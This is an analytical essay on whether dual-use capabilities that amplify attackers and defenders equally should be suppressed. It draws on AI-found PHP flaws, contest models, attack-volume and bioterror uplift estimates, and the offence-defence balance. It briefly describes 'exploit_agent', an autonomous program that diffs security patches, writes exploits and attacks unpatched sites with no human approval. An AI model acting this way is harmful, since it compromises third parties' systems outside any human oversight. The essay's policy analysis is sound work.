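# Whether dual-use capabilities that help good and bad actors alike should be suppressed

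## What it means for a tool to help good and bad actors alike

A dual-use capability is something a tool or AI system can do that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Aircraft carry passengers and drop bombs, and the genetics behind a vaccine is also relevant to making a virus deadlier. People who fund, build and regulate technology disagree about whether to hold such capabilities back or to leave them available and act against those who misuse them. The disagreement is hardest to settle when a tool helps good and bad actors equally, because some think the help cancels out while others think it can increase harm even if neither side gains an advantage.

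### Finding flaws in software

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of the world's websites. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that in August 2026 a researcher from the security firm Calif audited PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and found a flaw that lets a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* instead credits the discovery to Wiz, a security company within Google Cloud, whose team also worked with AI models. Someone had flagged this class of bug decades earlier, but it had seemed too hard to exploit.

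Defenders gained a great deal. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and site owners who installed them closed a hole that could have let an intruder take passwords and other data from the server's memory. But Protos cites an estimate that more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions of PHP too old to receive a fix. Mint reports that Amazon's monitoring system caught attack attempts before the announcement. Amazon could not say how the attackers had learned of the flaws, so the episode does not prove that AI found them for both sides.

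Better evidence of the attackers' gain came in November 2026, when Google's threat analysts found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the program took advantage of security updates being public. It compared a piece of website software before and after an update to work out what had been repaired, wrote an attack, and used it against sites still running the old version. No person approved the attacks. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an earlier case in which an attacker had a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. Google believes AI helped to develop that exploit.

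Dual-use tools help beginners as well as professionals. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a plug-in that more than 40,000 WordPress sites use. It took him six hours. Uplift is the term for how much more a person can achieve with a tool than without it. Otto reported the flaw, but a thief who found it the same way could have kept it secret.

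The engineer and the thief want the model to do largely the same work. It has to read the code, find the mistake, and build an attack that proves the mistake is real. Wiz's researchers also needed working attacks to study the PHP flaws and test the repairs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that many of the methods behind strong defences, including automated flaw-finding, also underlie attackers' tools. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the harmful capabilities and release the rest.

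### Equal amplification

Equal amplification means that a tool multiplies the effectiveness of beneficial and harmful actors by the same factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders find 100 flaws a month and attackers find 10. A tool that makes both sides five times as effective raises these figures to 500 and 50. Defenders still find ten times as many flaws as attackers, and their lead has grown from 90 to 450, but attackers now have 50 flaws instead of 10. Whether someone calls the tool neutral or fears it therefore depends on whether they look at the ratio or at the number of flaws attackers have.

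The factor also depends on what one counts. A defender who has found a flaw still has to write a repair and get people to install it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme to help maintainers of freely available software, notes that discovery alone does not protect users, and that maintainers must sort through more reports with the same time and resources. So a model might help both sides equally in finding flaws, multiplying the number each finds by five, while the number of repaired machines rises far less.

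### Suppression, penalty and governing use

Suppression means any deliberate step that stops, delays or narrows the development or spread of a capability. The word suggests a ban, but bans are only one end of a range. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, collects examples from very different fields:

- An international protocol of 1995 prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on a battlefield.
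- The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1952 allows secrecy orders on patents whose disclosure would harm national security.
- A US law of 1996, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, barred federal research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, while leaving private money alone.
- In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to slow the spread of strong encryption.

In a mild form of suppression, a developer builds a tool but limits who may use it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, out of general release and gave access to selected organisations that maintain critical software. This is suppression because it deliberately limits the model's spread, even though it is not a ban and some of the most exposed defenders had the model from the start.

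A penalty discourages the development of a capability without forbidding it. It varies in severity and can take the form of a lower score in a funding round, a tax, liability for damage, or extra conditions for release. The effect of a severe enough penalty can be hard to distinguish from that of a ban. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) offers nuclear technology as a plausible case. Opponents did not stop nuclear power as a whole, but they seem to have made certain types so expensive to develop that nobody did. Nielsen concludes more generally that public sentiment can change a technology's commercial potential.

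Governing use means leaving the capability available and acting on what people do with it, through monitoring, law and enforcement. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies already do some of this. They block accounts they can link to known malicious actors and run classifiers, which are programs that detect typical patterns of misuse, such as requests to write malware.

Such monitoring requires someone who can watch. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users send in their requests, and the company can refuse them, record them or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter it. This freedom benefits researchers and small firms. It also benefits attackers, who can move their work offline where no one can see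 it, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The operator of exploit_agent ran some of its models on his or her own computers. Governing the use of an open-weight model mostly means catching people by the traces their actions leave in the world, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Bostrom's statement that equal help is neutral

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early formulation of the view that equal help cancels out. His *Existential Risks* (2002) deals only with the gravest dangers. It defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A virus that killed everyone would meet this definition, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, however terrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Societies usually learn to manage dangers by trial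 and error, which is impossible with existential risks. The definition also counts a permanent failure to develop technology as an existential disaster, since that too would curtail humanity's potential, so it does not automatically favor holding technology back.

Bostrom's remark on neutrality came from an argument about bans. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he wrote, preventing its development is probably impossible, and someone will violate any ban. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but for others, such as self-replicating machines that could destroy the natural world, a single violation could be fatal. People can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards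 of other technologies. For example, vaccines should be developed early and biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

Bostrom wrote that "developments that advance offense and defense equally are neutral from a security perspective", unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible". In that case, they are an advantage to the extent that they increase those countries' technological superiority over potential enemies. He also noted that neutral developments can help against natural hazards and may have benefits unrelated to global security.

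Bostrom makes this claim in two sentences and does not argue for it there. It concerns only security, so a neutral tool may still be well worth having for its other benefits. It also depends on the tool helping both sides equally, and elsewhere in the same paper Bostrom warns that nothing guarantees defence will keep pace with offence. His example is a modified mousepox virus, which Australian researchers made by accident while designing a contraceptive for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

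Bostrom's condition also differs slightly from equal amplification, because it compares offence with defence rather than good actors with bad ones. Bad actors also defend themselves. The server with exploit_agent, for example, held a script for removing back doors that rival hackers had planted. Good actors sometimes attack, as when a company hires testers to break into its own network. A tool could advance attack and defence equally and still help one group more than the other, if that group had more use for it.

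The exception for responsible countries depends on who applies it, since a rival government using the same rule would exempt itself. The reasoning behind the exception is still sound up to a point, because a tool that would help everyone equally if everyone had it gives some an advantage when only they have it. A company that gives a powerful model to vetted defenders first is relying on this advantage.

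Nielsen, commenting on the passage, accepts that neutral developments bring considerable benefits, but he thinks they have a political cost which the word "neutral" hides. They shift power within a society towards the people who command technology. (He also doubts whether anyone can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones to begin with.)

### Who has to decide

Research funders face the question first, when a capability is still a proposal. They can reject the proposal, score it lower, attach conditions, or also fund a defence against the capability. But they control only their own money. Sandberg recounts that after the Dickey-Wicker amendment, private funding continued and several US states contributed their own money to keep researchers from leaving.

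AI developers have the most options. They decide whether to train a model for a task at all, how long to test it, who can use it, which requests to refuse and whether to publish the weights. They can revise most of these decisions later, but they can't undo publishing the weights.

A scientific journal can intervene only after the research is done, when an editor can reject the paper, delay it or ask the researchers to remove a dangerous detail. The mousepox result soon appeared in the open literature, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox more lethal. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain information from open biotechnology research programmes, however grave the danger.

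Governments can act at any stage, and only they can compel others to comply. They can prohibit, tax, impose liability, sign treaties, control exports and prosecute. They can also override a developer's decision about release. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice accompanying Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

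### Three answers

One answer is to penalise capabilities that help good and bad actors equally. Supporters argue that equal help still makes attackers more capable, and that good done elsewhere may not make up for the worst harm they do. A graded penalty would make developers and funders take that danger into account without forbidding the work, though honest users would bear part of the burden.

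Another approach is to treat such capabilities as neutral and govern their use. Supporters hold that the wrong lies in how a person uses a tool, and that defenders need the tool at least as much as attackers do. OpenAI takes this position on software security when it calls for giving more defenders access to capable AI. Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no particular policy, warn that overly broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive technology. This approach depends on police, courts and companies being able to detect misuse in time to limit the harm.

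The last approach is to have no general rule and decide case by case. The decision would depend on how harm grows as attackers become more capable, whether anyone can tell in advance that a tool will help both sides equally, how rare and how irreversible the worst harm is, how long a restriction would remain effective, how much existential risk the world faces without the tool, and what defenders lose while they wait. A program that finds flaws in website software and a technique that makes viruses deadlier might each amplify good and bad actors by the same factor, but a funder or government following this approach could treat them quite differently.

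## How equal help can change the total amount of harm

Economists have a simple model of conflict in which equal help cancels out exactly. It describes a single contest between one attacker and one defender, uses a fixed formula for who wins, and leaves out what the winner gains and the loser loses. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows where extra harm can come from and how equal help can sometimes reduce harm.

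### A contest in which equal help cancels

Suppose an attacker puts effort A into breaking into a system and a defender puts effort D into preventing it. The model sets the attacker's chance of success at A/(A + D). If A is 1 and D is 9, the attacker succeeds one time in ten. If both sides then get a tool that makes their effort n times as effective, the chance becomes nA/(nA + nD). The n's cancel, so the attacker still succeeds one time in ten.

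A contest function is a formula that turns two sides' efforts into chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, survey the ones economists use for lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, sports and war. They describe the cancellation as analytically convenient and think it probably explains why the formula that produces it is so popular. That formula can also be derived from theory, for example by assuming that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a certain kind of random luck, and that the better performance wins. Real attacks may still not follow the formula, since neither its convenience nor its derivation shows that they do.

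Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. The attacker's chance of winning is then 1/(1 + exp(k(D − A))), where A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts and k sets how much a given gap matters. Increasing both efforts by the same factor widens the gap, which helps whichever side was already ahead. If k = 0.04, an attacker with 50 units of effort facing a defender with 100 wins about 12% of the time, and doubling both efforts lowers that chance to about 2%. If the attacker had 100 units and the defender 50, doubling would raise the attacker's chance from 88% to 98%.

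Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited idealised conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference formula fits better where the weaker side has refuges, information is imperfect and the winner gets tired or distracted. Computer networks are arguably closer to the second case, since intruders rarely know the whole system and victims can keep backups out of reach.

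Contests can also end in a draw. Jia and colleagues describe a version that adds a constant s to the efforts in the denominator, so the attacker's chance of winning is A/(s + A + D). With s = 10, A = 1 and D = 9, the attacker wins 5% of the time and half of all contests are draws. If both sides become ten times as effective, the attacker wins 9% of the time because draws become rare. If a draw means that an intruder gives up, equal help increases the danger even though the ratio of efforts stays the same.

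*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models AI in cybersecurity and compares the effects of one more unit of AI investment by attackers and by defenders. At first, a unit of defensive AI can reduce insecurity by more than a unit of offensive AI increases it, but this advantage can shrink as defenders invest more. A tool that helps both sides equally today might therefore stop doing so after both have invested in it for a few more years.

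### More attackers, more attempts

These formulas all describe a single attack, but total harm also depends on the number of attacks. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year can carry out a certain attack, each tries once, and 1% of attempts succeed. On average, one attack succeeds every ten years. A new tool then enables a hundred people a year to carry out the attack, while defenders use the same tool well enough to hold the success rate at 1%. Now one attack succeeds every year on average, even though the offence-defence balance, meaning the cost of a given attack relative to the cost of preventing it, has not changed.

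To return to one success in ten years, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1%. In the ratio model, that means raising their effort from 99 to 999 units for each unit of the attacker's. They would need a tool that helped them about ten times as much as it helped each attacker.

Whether they can manage this depends partly on how many attackers one defence can stop. Repairing a flaw stops all hundred of them, but investigators have to divide their time among attackers. If the whole defence consisted of investigators, each attacker would face a tenth as much of it as before, and the success rate would rise from 1% to about 9%, giving nine successes a year instead of one.

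*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The paper distinguishes volume uplift, the factor by which AI increases the number of attacks, from efficacy uplift, the factor by which it increases an attack's chance of success. In the ratio model, equal amplification keeps efficacy uplift at one but does not limit volume uplift.

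The AI systems available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, though no single factor was consistently responsible. In the models of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but had little effect on the number targeting large ones.

These results are weak evidence about real attacks. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and the team calls the results illustrative. The analysis also leaves out any new defences, including those that use AI, because the team expected attackers to adopt AI faster. It therefore cannot show how much of the added harm defenders would have prevented with equal help.

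Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied similar reasoning to a much rarer attack, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He imagined an AI system that let an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan an attack. He estimated that the number of people able to engineer such a virus without being stopped would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. He also assumed that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology would be twice as likely to try.

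Righetti kept two other numbers fixed, the chance that an attack takes off as an epidemic (about 20%) and the deaths if it does (2.5 million). The yearly chance of an epidemic still rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. These figures show that an attack can become far more likely without becoming more effective. Like Murray and colleagues, Righetti did not give the defenders anything new, so his figures describe help for attackers alone.

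The attempts model can also overstate the danger. People who are able to attack may not want to, and professional criminals often face limits that a better tool does not remove. In the models of Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. The simulated experts attributed this to factors such as the risk of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure. A tool adds the most attempts where lack of skill was the main obstacle.

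### When defenders run out of flaws to find

So far equal help has mostly favoured attackers, but it can favour defenders when there are a limited number of ways to attack. For example, an attacker and a defender might separately search a program with ten flaws, each with the same chance x of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs the flaws it finds before anyone can exploit them, so the attacker can use only flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The chance of this is x(1 − x) for each flaw, so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰.

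| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | about 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | about 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | about 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | about 9% |

If attackers and defenders each find 10% of a program's flaws, a tool that raises both shares to 50% makes the program less safe. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so an attacker who finds more has more to exploit. A tool that raises both shares from 50% to 99% makes the program much safer, because the defender misses hardly any of the flaws the attacker could find.

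The result in this illustration depends on the small number of flaws. With a thousand flaws and both sides finding 99% of them, the attacker would still expect about ten usable flaws and would almost certainly have at least one. Both sides would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws to reduce that chance to 9%. An attacker who needs only one way in therefore keeps the advantage for much longer in large programs. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, which suggests that defenders of widely used software had previously been far from finding them all.

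Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this pattern and called it OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling. They objected to treating the balance as a fixed ratio, as if an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence must need $6 million to overcome $2 million. If a defender builds a wall along a border, attackers will go through any gap, so walling the whole border is far more than twice as good as walling half of it.

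When the two sides make equal efforts, their model of software flaws gives the same expected numbers as the middle column of the table. They also modelled a ground invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender doesn't know which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at that point, but it can't usefully fit more than one unit of troops there.

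If each side has one unit of troops and the defender spreads its unit evenly across ten points, the attacker can send its whole unit to one point and face only a tenth of a unit there. After losses, 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. But with five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker cannot get enough troops into the fight at any of them, and none get through.

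Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the 1944 Allied landings in Normandy. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, which forced the defenders to spread out, and then concentrated their own troops on five beaches. If both sides had had far larger armies, Germany might have been able to defend every plausible landing place. This claim can't be tested, but a more detailed military model, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that attackers gain from larger forces at first and lose from them later.

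They give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

- At any single point of attack, a defender who has covered it fully can reduce the attacker's success there to almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered much less well.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one.

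The second condition is often the doubtful one. If ten missiles are fired at a warship that launches ten interceptors, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target, one missile gets through on average. With a hundred of each, ten get through. The success rate stays at 10% while the number of attempts grows, as in the attempts model. To reverse this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably collide with or destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect larger numbers of missiles to favour the attacker, however many are fired. They think it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders would eventually benefit as drone swarms grow, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

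They left pathogen attacks and phishing for later work. Phishing seems unlikely to saturate, because it works by deceiving people, and there is no finite list of human mistakes for a defender to find and fix.

### Whether defenders get that far

Even for software, equal help reduces harm only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them and repair those flaws in time. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no new flaws appear while the two sides search, but programmers keep writing new code, which can keep defenders from approaching saturation.

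However, the assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can repair any flaw that both find. If they find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left to use once the defender repairs them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap helps the defender. Because this could offset the attackers' early gain from better tools, they called the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

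Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have rediscovered the flaws that defenders find. If so, finding and repairing those flaws does little to disarm attackers, and better tools for both sides would strongly favour attack. This is compatible with the x(1 − x) curve, where x is each side's chance of finding a given flaw, because his claim describes the beginning of the curve. When x is small, x(1 − x) is almost the same as x, so doubling both sides' chances nearly doubles the number of flaws the attacker can use.

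A more practical problem is that some defenders never use the tool. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, and that attackers gain if they invest and defenders do not. An average across companies can hide this gap. Suppose attackers find 99% of flaws, half of all companies find 99% and the other half find 10%. In the ten-flaw example, attackers have a 9% chance of having a usable flaw against a well-defended company but are almost certain to have one against a poorly defended company, so they will target the poorly defended ones. A shared repair can help those companies, since companies that use the same program do not each need to rediscover its flaws, but only if they install it. Even a perfect flaw-finder cannot protect websites whose version of PHP is too old to receive a fix.

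"Equal help" can mean that both sides are able to use the tool or that both sides actually use it. The saturation argument holds only if both sides actually use it.

### Unequal stakes

Total harm also depends on the size of each loss, which success rates and numbers of attacks don't measure. Suppose a tool multiplies both the benefits and the harms of what people do with it by n. If the benefits were B and the harms H, the net change is (n − 1)(B − H), so the added benefits and harms cancel only if B and H were equal to begin with. If benefits were $50 million and harms $10 million, a tool that doubles both produces a net gain of $40 million, while swapping the two figures produces a net loss of $40 million.

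Most people use most technology for useful things, so benefits (B) usually exceed harms (H), and a tool that multiplies both equally is usually better than neutral. But the formula holds only if value is proportional to the size of a gain or loss, and large losses are often disproportionately bad. A company with $10 million in reserve can survive a theft of $5 million. If a tool multiplies both its profits and the size of a possible theft by five, a single theft of $25 million ruins it before the higher profits arrive. Averaging good years with bad ones makes even less sense when a bad year could bring a catastrophe that nobody can recover from.

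Improvements in dual-use AI can make individual failures more damaging without making society worse off overall. A popular argument holds that as models improve, the best and worst things people can do with them move further apart, so a compromised account or a missed flaw does more damage than it used to. This is a good reason to worry about individual failures and about people who face the threat without having the defence. But if benefits of $50 million and harms of $10 million both double, the net benefit rises from $40 million to $80 million. The argument is strongest where a single failure can be ruinous, or where the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

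The term "offence-defence balance" adds to the confusion because, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes, it can refer to the difficulty of an attack or the extent of the damage, among other things. A finding that a tool leaves the balance unchanged may mean only that attacks are no easier relative to defence. Each successful attack could still do twice as much damage, for example because attackers can now steal a whole database instead of part of it.

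Total harm can even fall when the balance shifts towards offence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires expensive armies and any wars are large. A bigger offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. A further shift towards offence from an intermediate advantage would therefore leave these states better off. It is doubtful that this result carries over to hackers, because they do not have to maintain an army to deter their victims.

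### Benefits outside security

A model that can read code well enough to find flaws can also help people write programs that have nothing to do with security. Bostrom allowed for such benefits, which can outweigh the added harm when victims can restore their files and carry on. If a model lets people produce an extra $60 million worth of useful software a year and causes an extra $45 million in recoverable losses from break-ins, the net gain is $15 million a year.

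The people who gain are often not the people who lose, and cheaper software elsewhere doesn't help a clinic that has lost its patient records. Insurance or liability can compensate some of those who lose, but only for losses that money can make good. The timing of the damage also matters. An annual average may look reassuring when the damage comes as many small thefts, but if it comes as one enormous attack every fifty years, people could see benefits for decades before learning whether they outweighed the harm.

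### The break-even condition

If, without the tool, there are N attacks a year, each succeeds with probability p and a success causes an average loss of L, the expected yearly harm is N × p × L. If the tool multiplies these three quantities by v, e and l respectively, the extra harm is (v × e × l − 1) × N × p × L, and the tool breaks even when its benefits outside security equal this amount. If v × e × l is less than one, harm falls and the tool needs no other benefits to justify it.

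The formula already includes the defenders' gains, because better defence lowers e or l. Listing prevented break-ins as a separate benefit would count them twice.

In the earlier example, ten attackers with a 1% success rate and an invented loss of $50 million per success cause expected harm of $5 million a year. If the tool multiplies the number of attackers by ten and changes nothing else, expected harm rises to $50 million, and the tool's other benefits must be at least $45 million a year for it to break even. If it also doubles the loss from each success, they must be at least $95 million. If the number of attackers rises tenfold but defenders can use the tool to cut the success rate to a tenth, with the loss per success unchanged, expected harm stays at $5 million and the tool breaks even without other benefits. Knowing that a tool helps both sides equally sets e at one in the ratio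 model but doesn't determine v or l.

Passing this test does not show that unrestricted release is the best choice. Suppose unrestricted release brings $60 million in benefits and $45 million in extra harm, for a net gain of $15 million. Restricting access to vetted users might preserve 80% of the benefits while allowing only 30% of the extra harm, which would raise the net gain to $34.5 million. But if attackers got around the restriction and caused 90% of the extra harm anyway, the net gain would be only $7.5 million, and open release would be better. A restriction is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits lost.

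*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates expected harm for each route of attack by multiplying the added volume of attacks, their chance of success and the harm per success, then weighting the result by how exposed the model is under a given kind of release. It also sorts attackers into five tiers, from unskilled people who attack in large numbers to operators at the level of a nation state. Calculating harm separately for each tier makes sense, because the same tool may increase the number of amateur attackers tenfold without adding to what a state's hackers can already do.

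Applying the condition would require measuring how many people are able and willing to attempt an attack, how often attempts succeed, and how much the damage varies among successful attacks. For software, it would also require knowing what share of flaws each side finds and how many of them both sides find. Two teams could estimate this overlap by searching the same program separately and comparing their results. A large overlap would favor defenders, but it would not show whether the teams had found nearly all the flaws or had missed the same ones.

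Much of this information is hard to get. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little, mostly about successful attacks, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues' method also handles rare, enormous losses poorly, because experts struggle to judge extreme cases by intuition. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic, given the AI system he imagined, is 0.15% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI developed for defence will make people safer overall.

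Helping attackers and defenders equally does not determine how many attackers there will be, how many attempts they will make or how much damage they will do, and these quantities are also hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists about one kind of ransomware attack, the specialists' estimates of these quantities differed much more than their estimates of the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

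## Whether equal help can be recognised in advance

A rule about tools that help good and bad actors equally works only if someone can identify those tools. Funders and developers want to know before a tool exists, so they have to predict how much it will help attackers and defenders, and compare the two. Even with good predictions, the answer depends on who is attacking whom and what the attacker is after.

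### One tool, many balances

The offence-defence balance is a ratio of costs. If an attack costs $3 million and preventing it costs $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favours defence. A tool that makes both sides twice as efficient halves both costs, so the balance stays at 3:1. The concept comes from the study of war between states. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the thinking built on it as a collection of hypotheses rather than a theory in the strict sense.

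*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, argues that the most important mistake people make about the balance is thinking there is only one. The author imagines three countries: Countryland on the plains, Nationplace in the mountains and Stateground along an exposed coast.

| Attacker | Target | Aim | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Nationplace | Half its territory | 3:1, favours defence |
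| Countryland | Nationplace | All its territory | 1:1, even |
| Countryland | Stateground | Invasion | 1:2, favours attack |
| Nationplace | Countryland | Half its territory | 1:6, favours attack |

Mountains make it hard to seize half of Nationplace, but its population is too small to defend the whole country at once. If Nationplace makes itself only a little harder to attack, Countryland may decide to try to seize all of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between attack and defence also shifts as both sides invest more.

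Someone who claims that a tool helps both sides equally has to say which attacker, target and aim they mean. Even three countries form six pairs of attacker and target, and each attacker can have several aims. A program that finds software flaws might give a thief no added advantage over a bank that repairs its systems promptly, but give the same thief an added advantage over a clinic whose software no longer receives updates.

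Either of two rivals might attack first, so the author also multiplies the balances for the two directions. For Countryland and Nationplace, each seeking half of the other's land, the product is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, which favours attack. A dollar Countryland spends on attack offsets 33 cents of Nationplace's defence, while a dollar spent on defence offsets only 17 cents of Nationplace's attack. For Nationplace, the figures are $6 and $3. Both countries get twice as much from a dollar of attack as from a dollar of defence, even though Nationplace has the advantage in both roles. The product leaves out the total cost of an attack and what the attacker would gain, so it can't show that either country will attack.

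Multiplying is unnecessary when one side is always the defender. The author accepts that society is always the defender against a lone bioterrorist. Likewise, a shop is always the defender against a burglar. Equal help is easier to define in these cases than between rival states.

Better defence in one conflict can also make another conflict worse. Suppose Countryland builds walls that raise the balance for Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1. The product for the two countries rises from 1:2 to 3:1, and both now do better by defending. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them because the disease might spread back to its own people, and the walls would keep the disease inside Countryland. If the product for Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two products is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, and the system favours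 attack.

The author rightly treats the averaging as an open question. If the walls had raised the first product to 50:1, the average would be 1:1, but Countryland would still be exposed to a devastating epidemic. The story is also contrived, since it fails if people keep crossing the border. NDU Press (2021) gives a more ordinary military example, in which a temporary advantage in electronic warfare disables air defences and so allows a much more destructive air attack. Judging the jamming equipment only by its effect on electronic warfare would miss most of its importance.

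### Why informed people disagree

People who favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones have to say which are which. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often find a given answer obvious, but not the same answer. Three of his examples are:

- **Second-strike forces**, which let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack. They can devastate another country, but their purpose is to deter anyone from attacking. Much depends on how easily their owner could use them to strike first.
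- **Vaccines**, which protect people from disease but could also protect an invader who spreads one. Nielsen thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall, though he can imagine exceptions when a state develops them for biological warfare.
- **Geoengineering**, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some people see it as a remedy for global warming. Bostrom warned against forms that would let individuals change the climate on their own, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon.

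People disagree about missile shields because their effect depends on what governments do next. When US President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against long-range missiles in the 1980s, many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, even though it sounds purely defensive. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the shield stops 80% of those it faces. If the Soviet Union launches them all, 200 get through and the United States is ruined anyway. If the United States attacks first and destroys all but 50 of the warheads, only ten get through in reply. In this invented example, the shield is most useful to a country that has struck first, so a nervous Soviet government might attack before the shield is finished.

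A supporter could reply that a shield would also stop a few missiles launched by accident, and that the United States had no intention of striking first. People who agree on the 80%, which engineers can measure, can still disagree about whether to build the shield, because engineers cannot measure how Soviet leaders would react.

People also disagree about what counts as harm from brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine. Supporters told Nielsen that the devices might strengthen human thinking enough to put people on a more equal footing with far more intelligent future AI systems. Critics worry that companies, governments or hackers could use them to influence or control people. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* recommends asking "risk to whom or what?" and lists dignity, identity, privacy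 and autonomy among the things at stake. Two people could make identical predictions about a device and still classify it differently because one cares mainly about human survival and the other about privacy. Nielsen adds that the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet, such as who will own the technology and how centralised it will be.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* explains part of this disagreement by defining defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo. People want a system to be harder to disrupt only if they think it is worth keeping. For example, making AI models harder to trick into breaking their rules seems clearly good for safety, but it would also help a dictator who uses such models to monitor citizens, because dissidents would find it harder to trick them.

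### Sorting technologies by what they do

To make Bostrom's idea of differential technological development more practical, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues describe four kinds of technology. Risk-increasing technologies cause gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous by modifying it, while defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying it. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk. They offer the scheme as one way to generate policy options, which then need broader consideration.

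Sandberg's examples show how the categories can help evaluators. Locks introduced on nuclear weapons in the 1960s are a safety technology, so evaluators can compare a weapon with the lock to the same weapon without it. Solar power is a substitute for coal, so they can compare the two as ways of producing electricity. For a defensive technology, they can ask whether it acts directly on a particular danger. Sandberg observes that people often disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether the technology is good overall.

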